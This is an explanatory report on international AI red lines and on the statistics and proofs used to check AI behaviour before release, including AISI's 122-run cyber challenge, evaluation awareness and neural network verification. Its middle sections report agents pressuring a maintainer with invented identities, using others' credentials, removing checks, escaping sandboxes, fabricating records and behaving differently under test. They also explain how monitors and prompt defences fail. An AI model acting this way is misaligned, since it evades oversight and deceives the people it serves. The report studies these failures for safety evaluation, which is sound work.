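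The campaign leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats and does not endorse any particular red line. This probably helped it attract such varied supporters, but it also means their signatures are not evidence that they agree on the hard cases.

The organisers had hoped that governments would endorse the first red lines at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. The statement that 86 countries signed there contained no concrete commitments to regulate AI, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the head of the US delegation, said his country totally rejected global governance of AI. Russell called the commitments "not completely inconsequential" and urged countries to build binding commitments on them.

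On 7 September 2026, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked the countries that host AI development or belong to its supply chain to agree on international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). He said an AI is "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off. He also wanted independent verification (Arete News, 2026, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’*).

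Later that month, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The next day, Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the Security Council for agreements banning the use of AI to develop biological weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). The ban would limit what people do with AI. Amodei also asked for common standards for testing models.

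Other governments have supported international controls without settling on a list of forbidden behaviours. HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reports that 32 states and the European Commission signed a call by Norway and Finland to control the most advanced models. At the close of the Barbados summit on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to begin discussing a common framework for managing AI risks, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* describes the outcome as a political appeal and not an agreement, and finds no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. The summit closed less than six weeks before the Global Call's deadline.

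### What a short list leaves out

Even an agreed list would miss most of the harm that AI systems do. Invented court rulings and bad medical advice cross none of Russell's three lines. Some harm also builds up too gradually for anyone to tell when a system crossed a line. The Future Society reports that the experts in London discussed psychological harm to children, which can appear late and differs from child to child. They considered barring systems that can shift beliefs or create emotional attachments on a scale that threatens many users' autonomy, but a tester would have no obvious way to measure such a threat. The experts also wanted such cumulative harms monitored after release, because tests beforehand are not enough.

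Russell and the other council members describe red lines as a starting point and say that the list is not meant to be exhaustive. A system must stay behind the red lines to be acceptable, but one that does may still be harmful in other ways.

The council also hopes that red lines will lead to better safety engineering in general. A developer might have to understand its system much better to give a high-confidence guarantee about even one behaviour, and that understanding could help to prevent other failures. But this depends on how the developer complies. Securing a model's weights may stop it from copying itself, but the developer learns nothing from this about why it might try. Chen and colleagues found that training to improve the score on a single benchmark may not help elsewhere either.

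## Measuring how rare a failure is before release

A regulator who limits break-ins to 1 in 10,000 agent runs must also decide how many test runs a developer has to do to show that a system meets the limit. Finding no break-ins in testing is stronger evidence when there are more runs and when they are a fair sample of real use.

### How many clean runs a limit requires

Let p be the failure rate, and suppose that each run fails with that probability, independently of the others. The chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident of a limit, a tester looks for the value of p at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

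(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 1%. Lower limits need far more runs:

| Limit on the failure rate | Clean runs needed for 95% confidence |
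|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion |

Confirming a failure rate of one in a billion would take three billion trials, which equals three days of use for a system that people use a billion times a day.

If a system fails once during the test, its developer can still show that the system meets a limit of 1 failure in 10,000 runs, but needs about 47,000 runs instead of 30,000. With two failures, the developer needs about 63,000. The regulator has to set the number of runs before the test, because a developer that may extend the test after each failure gets several chances to pass.

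Many systems that meet the limit would also fail the test. A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 30,000, a third of the limit, would complete 30,000 runs without a failure only about 37% of the time. To pass nine times out of ten, a system would need a true rate of about 1 in 285,000.

Developers also have to recognise failures when they happen, and they use other models as graders because nobody can read 30,000 long transcripts. If a grader spots only half of the failures, n runs with no detected failures show only that the failure rate is below 6/n, rather than 3/n. As with filters, most alarms about a rare failure will be false. A grader that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless runs would raise about 3,000 false alarms in a test of 3 million runs, and people would have to check them all.

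### AISI's 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* gives unusually clear figures for a serious failure. In July 2026, AISI had agents work on a cyber security challenge in a simulated network. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

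The observed failure rate is

10/122 ≈ 8.2%

A 95% interval gives the range of true rates that fit this result reasonably well. Wilson's method, a standard way to calculate one, includes every rate p for which

|10/122 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/122)

The square root is the standard error, which measures how much the observed share typically differs from the true rate in 122 independent runs. Solving for p gives an interval of about 4.5% to 14%.

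This average combines models with very different rates. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had such an incident in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had one in 35 runs (3%). The other five models had none in 44 runs combined, but by the rule of three, their combined rate could still be as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence.

The runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages for other agents working on the challenge, along with accounts they could reuse, and later agents found and used them. The true interval is therefore wider than the formula suggests. Suppose that the runs fell into groups of ten and that the outcomes within a group had a correlation of 0.3. The 122 runs would then contain about as much information as

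122 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 33

independent runs, and the interval would be roughly 3% to 22%.

AISI's test conditions probably raised the rate. AISI deliberately gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, and it did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone. The public cannot use the models in this configuration. AISI also misconfigured some of the tasks, so that the agents wrongly believed they had to go beyond the intended scope to succeed. But in some runs the agents misbehaved even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended. AISI does not know how far the agents thought they were in a fictional scenario, and it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

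The 8% figure comes from one hard challenge in permissive conditions, so it is not an estimate of how often these agents fail in ordinary use. Still, it is strong evidence against any claim that, whatever the conditions, these agents almost never do such things. If the true rate in this test had been 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing even one failure in 122 independent runs would have been only about 1.2%. Supporting a claim of extreme reliability takes a very large test, even though a small one can refute it.

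### Older lessons from software testing

In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion about software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered software that must not fail more than about once in a billion hours, the kind of target that civil aviation sets for catastrophic failures. By the rule of three, confirming that rate takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand computers running simultaneously would still need about 342 years.

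Butler and Finelli argued that having separate teams write several versions of a program, and using the majority output, does not avoid the need for an impossible amount of testing. If the versions fail independently, the chance that most of them fail together is tiny, and engineers can calculate it from the much higher failure rates of the single versions. But Butler and Finelli objected that nobody can establish this independence without just as much testing. Developers who multiply the failure rates of several AI safeguards also assume that the safeguards fail independently.

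Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), asked how far a clean record justifies trust in the future. Suppose that a tester begins with no idea of the failure rate, λ, and treats all values as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, each value has a weight of e^(−λt), because high rates fit the clean record less well. The chance of another s hours without a failure is then

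∫ e^(−λ(t+s)) dλ / ∫ e^(−λt) dλ = t/(t + s)

When s equals t, the answer is one half. On this evidence alone, a program that has run for a year without failing has an even chance of doing so for another year. Littlewood and Strigini argued that very high confidence has to come largely from other evidence, such as knowledge of the design, and that this evidence is also hard to quantify. They did not conclude that a program with such a record is bad.

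Unlike the engineers of 1993, AI developers can generate millions of short answers in parallel, so three million chatbot tests are within a large company's reach. Testing agents that work for hours costs much more. At $10 a run, 30,000 runs cost $300,000 and 3 million cost $30 million. Changing the model or its instructions also creates a new system, so the old test record no longer strictly applies. The new system can behave worse than the old one. For example, GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor at staying within users' limits.

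### When the tests differ from real use

The rule of three holds only if the test cases come from the same mix of situations as real use. Developers often write test cases by hand or pick difficult ones, which helps them find faults but gives them little information about how common the faults are.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes OpenAI's attempt to get a more representative sample. The researchers took de-identified ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had the new model write the next answer. Other models graded these answers for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, including sexual content and deceiving the user about tools. The researchers used the share of bad answers as their forecast for the new model and later compared it with the rate in real use.

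The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, and made forecasts for earlier releases in retrospect. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When a behaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. In the categories where it could be compared with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, the method gave the right answer in 12 of 13 cases, and the prompts did so in 7.

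The simulation did not clearly beat a much simpler forecast, which assumed that each behaviour would be as common in GPT-5.4 as in the model before it. The simulation's estimate was closer to the actual rate for only 11 of the 20 behaviours. It did better when the rate had changed substantially, which is when a developer most needs a warning, and was closer for 8 of those 11 behaviours.

Williams and colleagues predicted that a form of reward hacking they call "calculator hacking" would occur in 1.7 of every 100,000 answers, but it occurred in 35.2, about 21 times as many. They trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as tools that did not respond realistically. Without those differences, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Better engineering might therefore remove much of the error.

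The study covered ordinary chats and left out business customers, file attachments and Codex. Agents are harder to simulate because each step depends on what their tools return, and those results must be simulated too. The researchers set a detection threshold of about 0.003%, or 1 in 33,000 answers, for new kinds of misbehaviour. At a billion answers a day, a behaviour just below that threshold would occur about 30,000 times a day.

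Outside evaluators would struggle to repeat the exercise. OpenAI acknowledges that they generally cannot see real conversations, which are private but often the best evidence of how a model behaves. Williams and colleagues also tried a public collection of chats, and the resulting forecasts were weaker but still informative.

### When someone is looking for the failure

Even a perfect sample of ordinary use would not measure the danger from attackers. Suppose one request in a million always produces a forbidden answer and the rest never do. A tester who tries 300,000 random requests has a 74% chance of seeing no failures. The average failure rate is one in a million, but an attacker who has found one of the failing requests can produce a forbidden answer every time and can share the request with others.

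Developers therefore search for failures as an attacker would. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published around the start of December 2026, describes auditor agents that use large amounts of computing for this search. They change a task or its environment, observe how the model responds, and adapt their next attempt. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked them, and trying to get out of a sandbox to recover lost data. In some cases, a model made up replacement records without telling the user.

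A search of this kind shows that a failure can happen and gives the developer something to fix. It does not measure how often the model fails in use, because the auditors choose situations to provoke misbehaviour, and some of these may never arise in use. If the auditors find nothing, the developer learns only that these agents did not find a failure with this much computing.

### Models that recognise a test

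A count of failures in tests is also a reliable guide to real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. Models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This ability was already well developed in 2025, when researchers from the MATS training programme and Apollo Research gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts, half of them from tests. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 at telling tests from real use, where guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge 1.0. It scored 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. However, the models tended to suspect a test too often.

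In a newer study, published on 3 November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared six models' behaviour in a test of whether agents respect warnings with their behaviour in similar real Codex sessions. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

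All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, although one might expect models to behave better when they suspect a test. The reason may be what they thought the test was for. They respected warnings 61.3% of the time when they guessed correctly that the test was about this, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting planted instructions, presumably because they took the warning for a trick. Infobae notes that the test cases matched real ones only approximately, and that six models are a small sample.

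The test therefore made these models look less safe than they were. However, OpenAI found that models that scored better on it also tended to behave better in real use. Such a test can help a developer choose between two models, but a regulator cannot use it to determine how often either will fail.

An error in the other direction would be more dangerous. Suppose that a model recognises 80% of tests and never misbehaves in those. Of 300 clean runs, only about 60 then provide evidence of what it does when it suspects nothing, so the bound on its failure rate in use rises from 1% to

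3/60 = 5%

The tester cannot tell which 60 runs these are. If the model recognised every test, no number of clean runs would establish an upper limit on the failure rate. Greater awareness of tests may have affected the large fall in covert actions after anti-scheming training, as OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) acknowledges.

Researchers mostly count the cases in which a model writes that it suspects a test, but a model may recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic wrote in its 2026 risk report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Signs that models recognise tests are also increasing. OpenAI found that reasoning about grading and oversight increased during the training of o3 and newer models. It also reported,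 in a safety report quoted by Mowshowitz, that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

Developers are trying to make tests more realistic, for example by building them from real internal transcripts. They have to keep improving the tests because newer models notice smaller inconsistencies. OpenAI warns that models may easily identify a test environment as artificial even if it seemed realistic to the previous generation.

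A developer would not need to count failures if it could show that a model lacks the ability to do something dangerous. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains that this argument assumes that the testers have thought of every route to the harm, that any model able to cause the harm could also do the test tasks, and that the testers have drawn out the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions for harm caused by people misusing a model. They see no way yet to justify them for models acting on their own, which might find routes that people overlook or deliberately underperform in the tests. They want developers to publish their assumptions and have outside experts review them.

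### Forecasting rare failures from smaller samples

A model picks its answers partly at random, so a request that it refused once might draw a harmful answer on the thousandth try. A tester who records only whether each answer was good or bad misses how likely that is. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the chance of a harmful answer to each tested request to estimate the risk from untested ones.

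For each test request, researchers estimate the probability that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour. They can do this by generating many answers to the same request and counting how many show it. They can also calculate the probability of a particular harmful answer directly from the model, which takes much less computation. Most requests have a probability close to zero, so much of the danger comes from the few with the highest probabilities.

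Let q(n) be the probability that only one request in n exceeds, which is roughly what to expect from the worst of n requests. Jones and colleagues found that it often follows a simple pattern:

−ln q(n) = C × n^(−k)

Here C and k are constants they estimate from the ten riskiest requests in the test. The pattern is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, and they extend this line to larger values of n. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood, gives some reason to expect such a line.

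For example, suppose that q is 1 in 10,000 for 100 requests and 1 in 100 for 1,000 requests. The logarithm halves when the number of requests grows tenfold. Continuing the pattern gives

| Number of requests | Expected probability for the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | about 32% |

A developer who tested 1,000 requests once each would probably have seen no failures. According to the forecast, however, 100,000 such requests would probably include one that causes a failure about a third of the time.

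Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts by having a model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small samples of these requests and checked them against the rest. When they used 900 requests to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts for the worst request were that close.

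A factor of ten is a wide margin for a safety limit, and the average error for the worst request, across all settings, was about fiftyfold. The forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. The new method also did reasonably well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being switched off, although the answers may not predict what an agent would do.

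The method needs test requests that resemble those in real use, so it does not solve the problem of unrepresentative tests. Jones and colleagues did not test it against attackers who adapt to a model's answers. Their largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many requests as the sample, but forecasting a billion uses from 1,000 tests means covering a million times as many. They expect the pattern to continue at that scale, but nobody has checked.

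Some failures may not lie on the line, such as those of Betley and colleagues' model with a trigger phrase. If no test request contains anything like the phrase, developers can't predict its effect from the ten riskiest requests. The forecasts are most useful for failures that become gradually more likely from one request to the next.

### Releasing in stages and watching use

Because tests before release leave so much uncertain, developers also release systems in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes three stages: research in closed environments, use by the company's own staff, and use by outsiders. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI monitors its most capable models in most settings, including all internal settings where they have tools.

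Limited early use can reveal failures that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's pre-release tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. It then built new tests based on those failures.

The rule of three shows how much protection a stage provides. Suppose that people use a system a million times in the first stage and that monitoring finds no failure. The developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3 in a million. If the next stage has 10 million uses, the expected number of failures there is at most

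10,000,000 × 3/1,000,000 = 30

Each time a developer expands use tenfold after a stage with no failures, it again risks up to 30 failures. When a failure could kill many people, a developer cannot accept even one to learn how often failures happen.

The calculation also assumes that later users resemble earlier ones and that monitoring catches every failure. A company's staff use its systems for different work than its customers do, and seldom seriously attack them. OpenAI adds that its monitors may miss misbehaviour, that rare failures may take a long time to appear, and that safeguards that block an action also hide what the model would have done next. In one case, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, the workplace chat service, and the agent switched off security alerts because it took the instruction to include them. A tester would have had to foresee that misunderstanding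 to test for it.

Staged release is least useful for open-weight models. A developer can have its own staff use the model first, but it cannot return to an earlier stage once it has published the weights.

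## What can be proved about an AI system's behaviour

A mathematical proof can rule out a failure in every case, including on inputs an attacker would choose, while tests cover only the cases someone runs. Engineers already prove useful facts about ordinary software, for example that one program cannot read another's memory. Whether they can do the same for an AI system depends on how it is built and how precisely they can state what it must not do.

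### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1951 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no single procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given property. This result, known as Rice's theorem, applies to any property of what programs do, provided that some programs have it and others lack it.

Alan Turing showed that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop. It follows that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever send an email. Suppose a company had a checker that could. To find out whether some program P stops, someone could write a new program that runs P with its email disabled and then sends one message. The new program sends an email if and only if P stops, so the checker could be used to decide whether any program stops, which Turing showed is impossible. The same argument rules out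 a perfect checker for whether a program ever breaks into a computer.

The theorem still allows a checker to be right about every program it approves, as long as it sometimes rejects harmless programs or gives no answer. People can also prove facts about a particular program, especially one they wrote with the proof in mind.

Rice's theorem also concerns programs with no limit on memory or running time. A language model with a maximum input length does a limited amount of arithmetic for each token, so in principle a tester could settle any question about its next token by trying every input. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of different prompts of 1,000 tokens is

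100,000^1,000 = 10^5,000

The obstacle to proving how such a model behaves is therefore its size. Rice's theorem applies more closely to agents that write and run their own programs. It also limits filters, because no filter can decide, for every program a model might write, whether running it would do harm.

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied computability theory to a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any person. They assume that it would include every program a general-purpose computer can run, and that its input could be as complex as the state of the world. Strict containment would require simulating it, which they argue is infeasible in theory and in practice. The argument applies to containment that depends on predicting what an unrestricted program will do. Engineers can also restrict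 what a program is able to reach, which requires no such prediction. For example, a computer without a network connection cannot send emails, whatever program it runs.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, use Rice's theorem to argue that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary model's outputs meet a given standard. However, they propose that developers could build systems only from a finite set of operations already proved acceptable. These systems would meet the standard by design, so developers would not have to impose it on a finished model. Melo and colleagues also want every model to be guaranteed to stop after a finite number of steps, which would settle Turing's question of whether a program ever stops.

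Building a system from proven operations guarantees only properties that carry over when the operations are combined. If two programs each leave a file unchanged, running one after the other leaves it unchanged too. But steps that are harmless individually can cause harm together. OpenAI's agents, for example, got to Hugging Face partly through routine steps. The method also does not fit today's leading models, which developers train rather than assemble from proven operations.

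### A theorem about prompts

Preference training makes unwanted answers rarer but does not bring their probability to zero. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved that, under certain assumptions, for any unwanted behaviour that remains possible, however rare, there is a prompt an attacker could use to make it likely.

They treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

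P(text) = w × P_bad(text) + (1 − w) × P_good(text)

Here w is the weight of the bad source before anyone has entered a prompt. A prompt changes the weights. After it, the odds of the bad source against the good one are

w/(1 − w) × P_bad(prompt)/P_good(prompt)

so a prompt that is far more typical of the bad source gives that source a larger share of what the model writes next.

The proof assumes that the bad source goes on behaving badly after any prompt. If every sentence has a score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good), the bad source's average must never rise above some negative number, γ. The proof also assumes that the two sources stay distinguishable: on average, each further sentence from the bad source must add at least d to the logarithm of the odds. Then, for any small number ε, some prompt brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. The guaranteed length of this prompt,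 in sentences, is

(ln(1/w) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) / d

Because w appears inside a logarithm, making the behaviour much rarer lengthens the prompt only slightly. With d = 5 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 5.3 if w is one in a billion, so six sentences are enough. If w is one in a trillion, it gives 6.7, or seven sentences. These values lie within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Meta's Llama models.

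They also tested the theory on Llama 2 13B, a chat model that had been through preference training. They estimated that about three sentences of prompting would be enough to produce one unwanted behaviour, and the model showed it at roughly that length. Adding an instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. The researchers had to use a stand-in for the bad source because nobody can extract one from a real model, so the result supports the theory but doesn't confirm its assumptions.

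According to the paper's abstract, the result holds for any behaviour with a probability above zero, but the theorem requires more. For example, a model might invent a court ruling in one answer in a million, whatever the prompt. The probability is above zero, but no prompt can raise it. The theorem does not apply here because the model contains no source that keeps misbehaving once it has begun.

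Real language models tend to continue in the manner of the text they receive, so the assumptions are plausible for behaviour such as rudeness or playing a malicious character. It is less clear that they hold for isolated errors, or for an agent's decision to use a password it has found. Wolf and colleagues score single sentences, so judging a long answer or a sequence of actions would need a different scoring rule.

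The theorem also covers only the model itself, with fixed weights, and leaves out defences such as classifiers that a company may use to block the prompt or the answer. Some common defences within the framework help only a little. For example, if the system generates n answers and shows the best one, the prompt guaranteed to defeat it grows by (ln n)/d sentences, which is about 1.4 for a thousand answers when d is 5. Standing instructions from the developer work better, because the attacker's prompt must then grow in proportion to their length. In a conversation, the model's own refusals also make the attack harder.

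The formula sets no limit on how long it takes to find a suitable prompt. AISI's tests on biological misuse showed that this time has increased greatly for the best-defended systems. Preference training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt, though this has not been proved. Wolf and colleagues estimated that d was about five times higher in the chat model than in the model before such training, on the two behaviours they measured.

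### A model of the world, a specification and a verifier

A proof is easier to obtain if developers plan for it from the start. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Russell and Bengio, describes a family of approaches based on this idea, each with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that, if the world model is correct, the system meets the specification.

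For example, an AI system might control the inlet of a water tank 100 centimetres deep. The world model might include the assumptions that the inlet can add at most 5 centimetres a minute, that the outlet always removes at least 1, that both flow steadily during each minute, and that the sensor is accurate to within 2 centimetres. The system reads the sensor once a minute. The specification is that the water level must never exceed 100 centimetres.

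Suppose that the inlet stays shut for a minute whenever the reading is above 94. If the reading is 94 or less, the true level is at most 96, so a minute later it is at most

96 + 5 − 1 = 100

If the reading is above 94, the inlet is shut and the level falls. A tank that starts at or below 100 centimetres is therefore still at or below 100 a minute later, and the same is true of every later minute. The verifier checks these steps. The result holds for any pattern of demand that the world model allows, including patterns nobody has tested.

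The verifier also needs to know that the AI obeys the rule. One way is to prove that the neural network shuts the inlet for every possible set of inputs with a reading above 94. A simpler way is to put a short conventional program between the AI and the inlet that shuts the inlet whenever the reading is too high. The proof is then about the short program, so nobody has to understand the network. Engineers can get around Rice's theorem in practice by proving something about a system that they designed to be easy to check.

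If the sensor sticks or somebody fills the tank with a hose, the tank overflows even though the proof is still mathematically correct. A specification can allow for this by setting a maximum probability of failure. If records show that such events affect fewer than 1 in 10,000 tanks a year, the chance that a given tank overflows in a year is below 1 in 10,000. That number comes from observation, and rare events are difficult to measure.

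The specification can also be wrong. If it requires only that a hospital's water tank never overflow, a system that keeps the tank empty satisfies it, even though the hospital needs the water.

### What verifiers can handle

Proving something about the network itself is harder, and researchers hold an annual competition to measure progress. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 verification tools.

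The most successful tools calculate limits on each unit's output from the limits on its inputs, layer by layer. These limits can be too loose. Suppose that a network has two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1, and computes

max(0, x − y) + max(0, y − x)

Each term lies between 0 and 1, so adding their upper limits proves only that the total is at most 2. Splitting the problem into two cases proves that the total is at most 1. If x is at least y, the second term is 0, and if y is larger, the first term is 0. In both cases only the other term remains, and it is at most 1.

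Each such unit can double the number of cases. A network with 300 of them could require checking up to 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90, so good tools save time by checking cases in groups.

One of the competition's standard examples is a network of 300 units that takes five numbers describing two aircraft and advises a pilot which way to turn to avoid a collision. Other tasks involve checking whether a controller keeps a simulated vehicle stable, or whether the estimated remaining life of an aircraft part changes in the right direction as sensor readings change. Many involve checking whether an image classifier gives the same answer when every pixel changes slightly.

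The largest network in the competition is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and some of its tasks allow only a single pixel to change. The tools did not necessarily solve all of its tasks. Language models use an architecture called the transformer, which is harder to verify. The networks in the competition's transformer benchmark have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, because its designers cut the number of layers to make the problem manageable. A language model with a trillion parameters is about 13 million times larger than the largest of these. Ladner and colleagues cite early work towards verifying large GPT models but still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

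Even for small images, a proof is often out of reach. Six networks in a new benchmark had training designed to make them easier to verify:

| Images | Largest change allowed to each pixel value | Correct answers | Correct and proved stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10, wider network | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
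| CIFAR-10, wider network | 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% |
| TinyImageNet (200 kinds of object) | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |
| TinyImageNet, wider network | 1/255 | 41.9% | 28.4% |

Of the two CIFAR-10 networks that have to withstand the smaller image changes, the wider one gives more correct answers than the narrower one, but fewer of its answers were proved stable. One reason is that the leading tool ran out of time on 14% of the wider network's images, after more than 16 minutes on each. Across all six networks, the tool failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 tasks. Networks that have to withstand larger changes also make far more mistakes on unaltered images, so developers give up accuracy to get provable stability.

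One benchmark does involve language. A larger model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters sorts the lists into two classes. In one version, the network must recognise when someone is asking whether they are talking to a machine. The benchmark's designers reworded each question in several ways and drew the smallest 30-dimensional box that contained the lists for all its wordings. A verifier can prove that the small network classifies every point in the box correctly. The proof does not cover rewordings that fall outside the box, or the larger model that produces the numbers.

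Verifiers are also programs, and they contain bugs. In the competition's main track, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked the required evidence. The winning tool gave one such answer, and an unfinished prototype gave 955. Many verifiers also treat numbers as exact, whereas computers round them, so results very close to a limit can depend on the software that runs the network. The organisers eventually want each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check, but for now a regulator would often have to trust the verifier.

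### The Safeguarded AI programme changes course

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), may be the largest public test of the guaranteed safe approach. When it began in 2024 under Dalrymple, it aimed to show that leading AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. A "gatekeeper" would check the AI's proposed actions against a world model and a specification. ARIA hoped the demonstration would build agreement to release powerful AI only with such gatekeepers.

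In November 2025, ARIA cancelled a planned £18 million award for developing specialised AI. Dalrymple said in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that general models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably acquire the needed abilities anyway. ARIA moved the money to tools for writing and checking proofs. It later dropped the second phase of its work on physical systems. According to the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available.

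Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. By December, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* was inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, though ARIA had not yet announced the winners of an earlier round. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each finished system. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

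The purpose of the proofs has therefore changed. The original programme aimed for guarantees about what an AI system does in the world, while the new one mainly uses AI to write proofs about other software. This goal is more modest, but nobody has to trust the AI, because a small, reliable program checks every proof. An AI can pass ordinary tests by writing code that handles only the test cases, but that code would fail here because the proof must cover all cases. The AI could still exploit a careless specification, so people have to review what each proof claims.

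The change of course is weak evidence against the original idea. ARIA attributes it to the speed of AI progress and the lack of political agreement, and reports no technical result showing that gatekeepers cannot work. But the programme has not shown that they can work for a general-purpose system.

### The missing model of harm

The main objection to guaranteed safe AI is that nobody has an adequate formal model of the world or of harm. A few numbers are enough to model a water tank, but a chatbot talks to millions of people about any subject, and the effect of an answer depends on what each person knows, believes and does next. To prove that a chatbot never helps anyone to build a weapon, a developer would need an exact definition of help and a model of the chatbot's users.

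A simpler world model would make the proof easier but leave out possible routes to harm, while a more detailed one would be harder to verify and easier to get wrong. Ammann acknowledges part of this difficulty, writing that as proofs grow, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people must examine carefully. Specifications also reflect choices about acceptable risk, and the people affected may disagree about those choices in ways that mathematics cannot settle.

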